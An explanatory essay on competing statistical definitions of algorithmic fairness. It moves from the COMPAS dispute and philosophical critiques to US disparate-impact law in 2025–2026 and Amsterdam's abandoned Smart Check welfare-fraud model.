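The false positive rate can therefore improve without anyone being better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start charging more Black people with minor drug offences, and that courts release them all as low-risk. In ProPublica's data, 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested had a higher-risk label. Arresting another 1,637 Black people who were labelled low-risk and not rearrested would reduce the rate from 45% to 23%, the same as for white defendants, but the original 805 would still have the higher-risk label.

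A higher false positive rate for one group also does not mean that a score predicts less well for that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model of violent rearrest in Broward that ranked a person with such a rearrest above a person without one 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% of the time for white defendants, although false positives were much more common among Black defendants. They could equalise the false positive rates by making the predictions for Black defendants worse, but only when the ranking was right just 57% of the time, barely better than chance.

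Equalising the rates with separate cut-offs also has a drawback. If detention is justified at a risk of 25% or more, the cut-offs would have to be about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the wrong way round, as its own discussion shows.) Courts would then detain some white defendants whose risk was below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk was above it, often into Black neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a longer version of the paper, conclude that enforcing the usual definitions typically leads to policies that could be improved for everyone involved.

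This is a strong argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of discrimination, but a weaker one for a single cut-off, which is only as fair as the risk estimates behind it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, and they recommend predicting violent crime because they expect less bias in those arrests. They also accept that separate cut-offs could be justified if detention did more damage in one community than in another. Whether it does is partly an empirical question and partly a moral one, so their proposal does not settle the disagreement over values.

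### Coins and people

Hedden argues that almost none of the statistical definitions is a requirement of fairness. In his example, each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B, and an algorithm predicts heads for anyone whose coin has a chance above 50%.

Room A has 12 people with a 75% coin and 8 with a 12.5% coin. Room B has 10 people with a 60% coin and 10 with a 40% coin. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The algorithm's results are nevertheless different:

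| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the best possible information, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room. Yet it violates demographic parity, predictive parity and error rate balance. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration within groups remains a plausible requirement of fairness. He also argues for requiring calibration on the grounds that, without it, the same score would be evidence of different risks for people in different groups.

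Hedden thinks calibration may be necessary for fairness but is probably not sufficient. This fits the earlier example of the malicious official whose calibrated scores led a court to detain only Black defendants. Hedden also allows that violating the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness.

Even calibration can conflict with other ideas of fairness. In a variant of the example, the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10% coin and everyone in room B has a 30% coin. Calibrating the scores within each room requires using room membership. This violates blindness, which Hedden would give up.

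One reply is that the example concerns predictions, while the COMPAS dispute concerned what happens to people. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that predictive parity bears on what to believe about someone and error rates bear on how to treat them. She gives more weight to error rates because fairness is about treatment. She focuses on the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, because a large difference between groups may mean that a system gives one group the benefit of the doubt more often than another. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman treats this as a sign of possible unfairness that calls for an explanation, not as proof. That is sensible, because the ratio also differs between Hedden's rooms (3 in room A and 1 in room B).

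Hedden answers that any unfairness then lies in the decisions, not the predictions. He adds that people in the rooms could win or lose money on the predictions without anyone being treated unfairly because of their room. This defends his claim about algorithms, but it leaves much of the original dispute open, because Brisha Borden's complaint would be about what the label might lead a judge to do.

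A second reply, summarised in *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023), is that a coin's label describes only that coin, whereas a person's risk score comes from the records of other people who resemble them. Hertweck and the three colleagues with whom she made this objection argue that these kinds of prediction differ morally and may need different fairness requirements. Hedden concedes that his rooms are unlike races, which have a history of oppression and affect both people's records and their behaviour. He replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary. That is correct, but a criterion could still be necessary for groups such as races, and an example with random rooms cannot test that.

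Others have tried to revise the definitions. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, argues that suitably modified versions of predictive parity and error rate balance are compatible. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or other morally arbitrary traits. On this principle, someone who thinks that only a person's actual future conduct can justify detention has reason to want equal error rates, while someone who thinks that high risk is enough has reason to compare people with the same risk. The principle clarifies the disagreement but does not end it, because people still have to agree on what justifies detention.

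Hedden has made a good case that a score should mean the same thing for every group. But many different scores can meet that condition, and the condition does not determine what a court may do to someone with a high score. No one has shown that a single definition is right both for scores and for the decisions based on them.

### Narayanan's second thoughts

Four years after the tutorial, Narayanan was much less cheerful in Princeton's James Baldwin lecture, published as *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination* (2022). ProPublica's investigation had drawn him into the field because it replaced anecdotes with data, but he had come to see it as an exception. He said that quantitative methods, as researchers commonly used them, had become "tools for justifying racism and excusing inaction".

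Narayanan first objected to researchers' usual presumption that there is no discrimination until someone proves it. This presumption puts the burden of proof on the people who may have suffered discrimination, and it can miss small biases that add up. About 7% of the workforce at Fortune 500 companies was Black, but only about 1% of chief executives were. Narayanan calculated that a 2.5% bias in quarterly performance reviews, compounded over 20 years, could produce this sevenfold difference (1.025 to the power of 80 is about 7.2). Detecting a bias that small would take tens of thousands of reviews. The calculation shows how discrimination could stay hidden, but it doesn't establish that discrimination caused this gap.

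His second example was a study of Uber drivers, several of whose authors worked for the company. It attributed a 7% gap in hourly earnings between men and women to differences in driving location, experience and speed. It also noted that women were 2.7 times as likely as men to leave the platform, but did not investigate why. If harassment drives women out, it also reduces their experience, so adjusting for experience may remove part of the discrimination the study is meant to detect.

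Narayanan also criticised regulators' use of group measures. Some hiring tools score candidates on short videos, and he called them elaborate random number generators. Regulators mainly checked whether such tools selected fewer Black applicants than white ones. A tool that chose at random would pass that check and satisfy error rate balance, since every applicant would have the same chance of selection, but it would be a bad way to choose employees.

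In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan goes further, arguing that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the institution and its appeals process. He asks whether COMPAS would be just if it had shown no racial disparity, since jailing people for crimes they have not committed might still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls such objections non-comparative, because they do not depend on how anyone else is treated.

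Narayanan still saw a use for numbers. In the lecture he presented ProPublica's false positive rates as its critical finding, and in 2025 he described fairness measures as useful for diagnosing a problem but not as targets to meet. He called the search for one true definition unfruitful in 2018 and reported in 2022 that it had failed, arguing both times that mathematics cannot resolve a conflict between values. In the lecture he said that resolving such conflicts is the work of democratic debate, which is "slow, messy, and painful".

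## What does a principle or law that says "fair" settle?

Public debate has so far produced more agreement on the word "fair" than on any way of measuring fairness. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 documents in which companies, governments and other organisations set out ethical principles for AI. Justice or fairness appeared in 68 of them, second only to transparency, which appeared in 73.

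The figure of 68 overstates the agreement. Jobin and colleagues grouped related terms under one principle, and this group included diversity, accessibility and redress, so a document could count without using the word "fair". Some documents called for less bias in data, others for a right to appeal against decisions, and others for wider access to AI and its benefits. Companies mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

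Later counts disagree on where fairness ranks. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists several, including a 2023 review that found 17 principles in 200 guidelines. One 2022 review found fairness among the four most common principles, but another from that year, covering 70 guidelines, found that transparency, privacy and accountability were dominant.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) catalogued 791 measures for AI ethics, and 367 of them concerned fairness, more than twice as many as for any other principle. But the best-known principles do not specify which measure to use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, revised its AI principles in May 2024. They call for respect for "human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy". This wording does not specify a fairness criterion,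 as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, so ProPublica and Northpointe could both endorse it and still disagree about COMPAS.

### Does the shared word hide a disagreement?

One view is that such agreement is mostly about words, and that people can sign a principle because it leaves out whatever they disagree about. *Data Governance* makes this point about Aristotle's rule of treating like cases alike, which "commands assent and settles nothing" until someone decides which similarities matter. In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe compared people with the same label, while ProPublica compared people with the same later rearrest record, so each could accuse the other of treating like cases differently.

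Vague agreement can also do harm. If a company promises fairness without naming a measure, nobody can show that it has broken the promise. Jobin and colleagues mention the suspicion that companies publish principles partly to avoid regulation.

The other view is that fairness is what philosophers call an essentially contested concept. People share enough of the idea to argue about it, and arguing over what it means is a normal part of using it. Most people would accept that an institution needs a reason for treating two people differently, that the reason must be relevant to the decision, and that dislike of a group is not such a reason. These requirements rule out many practices, including the malicious official's scores, even though those scores were calibrated.

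A promise to be fair also makes it hard for an institution to defend never checking for bias, whichever measure of fairness it prefers. The city of Rotterdam told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

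The second view explains more, because people use the word "fair" to criticise institutions and sometimes succeed. But it helps little with a case like COMPAS, where both sides had relevant reasons.

### A rule with a number in it

Some rules do specify a measure. In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover hiring tests and other ways of choosing staff. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

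Suppose an employer's screening software selects 100 of 200 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the ratio is 0.70 and the software fails the four-fifths rule. If it selected 40 Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.80 and it would pass. The rule is a loose version of demographic parity. An employer whose software fails may still keep it after validating it, which means showing that its results are related to the job.

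Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen staff with AI to conduct bias audits. The audits report a similar ratio, but the law sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.50 can therefore comply with the audit requirement, although it may still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

The ratio is easy to calculate, but it can hide large differences. If a test passes 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.92, well above four-fifths, yet Black applicants are five times as likely to fail (10% against 2%). The ratio also doesn't measure how well the people selected do the job. In Broward County, 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants received the low-risk label, a ratio of 0.63. Northpointe would have objected that this ignores the difference in base rates, as it did to ProPublica's figures.

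### When both sides claim equal treatment

The Uniform Guidelines apply the legal doctrine of disparate-impact liability, under which an employer may be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even if the employer did not intend this. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to performance in the jobs at issue. The Supreme Court ruled that Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

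Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever possible. The order, which Ballotpedia's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* reproduces, rests on the principle that "all citizens are treated equally under the law". Trump took this to guarantee equal opportunity but not equal outcomes.

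The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives the administration's full argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It reasons that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear liability will watch the racial results of their decisions and adjust them, which means deciding by race. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which faced possible liability after white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The department could keep the results and risk a claim, or discard them and deny promotions because of race.

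The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. In its view, a disparity matters only when it strongly suggests intentional discrimination. It also concluded that an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and that aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related.

Defenders of the doctrine also appeal to equal treatment. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the doctrine protects qualified workers from unfair barriers, including those that AI screening tools create. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), would ask of any such tool, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" *Disparate Impact Under Fire*, by the law firm Potomac Law, describes the dispute as part of a long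 debate over what "equal opportunity" means.

Both sides condemn rejecting someone because of their race, but they disagree about what a gap in selection rates shows. The Office of Legal Counsel treats it as a possible clue to a hidden motive, while Burrows considers an unnecessary barrier wrong even without a bad motive. Under the Office's reading, the employer with the 0.70 ratio could defend its software by showing that it was a rational way to choose staff. Burrows would want evidence that the software measured something the job required.

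The worry about racial adjustments is reasonable, because an employer could raise the ratio to 0.80 simply by passing five more Black applicants. But an employer can also drop a requirement that has little to do with the job, as Duke Power could have done. The Office of Legal Counsel objects even to race-neutral changes if they are meant to alter the racial balance. That makes it hard for an employer to act on any disparity, even one caused by a poor test.

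Federal agencies have largely adopted the administration's view:

- In September 2025 the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025).
- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The Interior and Transportation departments followed in 2026, as the National Law Review reported.
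- In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that ends its use of the doctrine in fair-lending enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).
- In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report the race and sex of their workers. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, noted that this could affect efforts to protect workers from discrimination.

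The doctrine nevertheless survives in law. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private parties or under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026). In October two organisations sued over the new lending rule, in what Rouzer described as a defence of "equal access to credit" (*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). A disparate-impact case is also on its way to the Supreme Court (Law360, *High Court To Weigh Disparate Impact*).

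The four-fifths rule may not last much longer. The Uniform Guidelines were still in effect in June 2026, but the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive portions of them. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC had not yet issued the final rule, but its agenda projected one in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The EEOC expected other agencies to remain free to interpret the guidelines as before.

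### Amsterdam chooses a measure

Amsterdam had to choose its own measure of fairness. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a greater share of applications with errors.

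Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The city left out sex, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so any bias in the caseworkers' judgements could pass into the scores. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results and calculated several fairness measures for the original model:

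| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged for investigation | 35% | 53% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 40% | 33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| FPR | 26% | 44% |

The pattern resembles the one in Broward County. Non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their applications were more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts, but flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. By the standard of predictive parity, the model slightly favoured non-Dutch applicants.

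The city chose the third measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It thought the second measure focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency, and rejected it.

The chosen measure is easily confused with the false positive rate, which is the share of people wrongly flagged among those with nothing wrong in their applications. Based on these figures, about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, as it did for Dutch applicants, its false positive rates would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. Amsterdam could have met its own definition while innocent non-Dutch applicants still faced a higher risk of investigation than innocent Dutch applicants.

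To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the others, it did the reverse. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, on the city's measure:

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
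| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Nearly equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The correction largely achieved its purpose in testing, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and the gap between parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, because the impossibility results do not prove that every improvement on one measure worsens another. In the original model, for example, flagging fewer innocent non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the gaps in both the false positive rate and the overall share flagged.

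People who would be affected by Smart Check had objected from the start. In 2021 the city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. The council's advice led the city to use fewer variables and to exclude age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, saying that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports these objections and those of Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city. De Zwart warned that correcting for nationality could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, for instance. He also questioned whether a city should judge people by past data at all, an objection that no choice between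 the measures in the table would have answered.

The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. Smart Check flagged more people than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, as the table shows. Lighthouse Reports thought the city had set the cut-off too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversal. The sample was fairly small for comparing groups, so chance may have contributed.

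Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project's manager had wanted about another year to improve the model, but conceded that the city could not definitely say that it was not discriminating.

The commitment to fairness led Amsterdam to test the model, disclose the results and eventually give the project up. But the city then returned to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back was also a decision. The city has promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times.

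### Systems that make no single decision

The four-fifths rule and Amsterdam's measure both require a list of people and a yes-or-no result for each. An employer who uses a language model to screen applicants has such a list and can calculate selection rates. But the same model may also draft references, summarise complaints and answer medical questions. These uses often have no fixed group of applicants, and no later outcome shows which answers were wrong.

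Equal treatment is also harder to define for conversations. A man and a woman who ask which cancers they should be screened for need different answers. But if they have the same experience and ask what salary to request for the same job, they should get the same answer. A developer who promises fairness therefore has to decide which differences between people are relevant to each kind of question.
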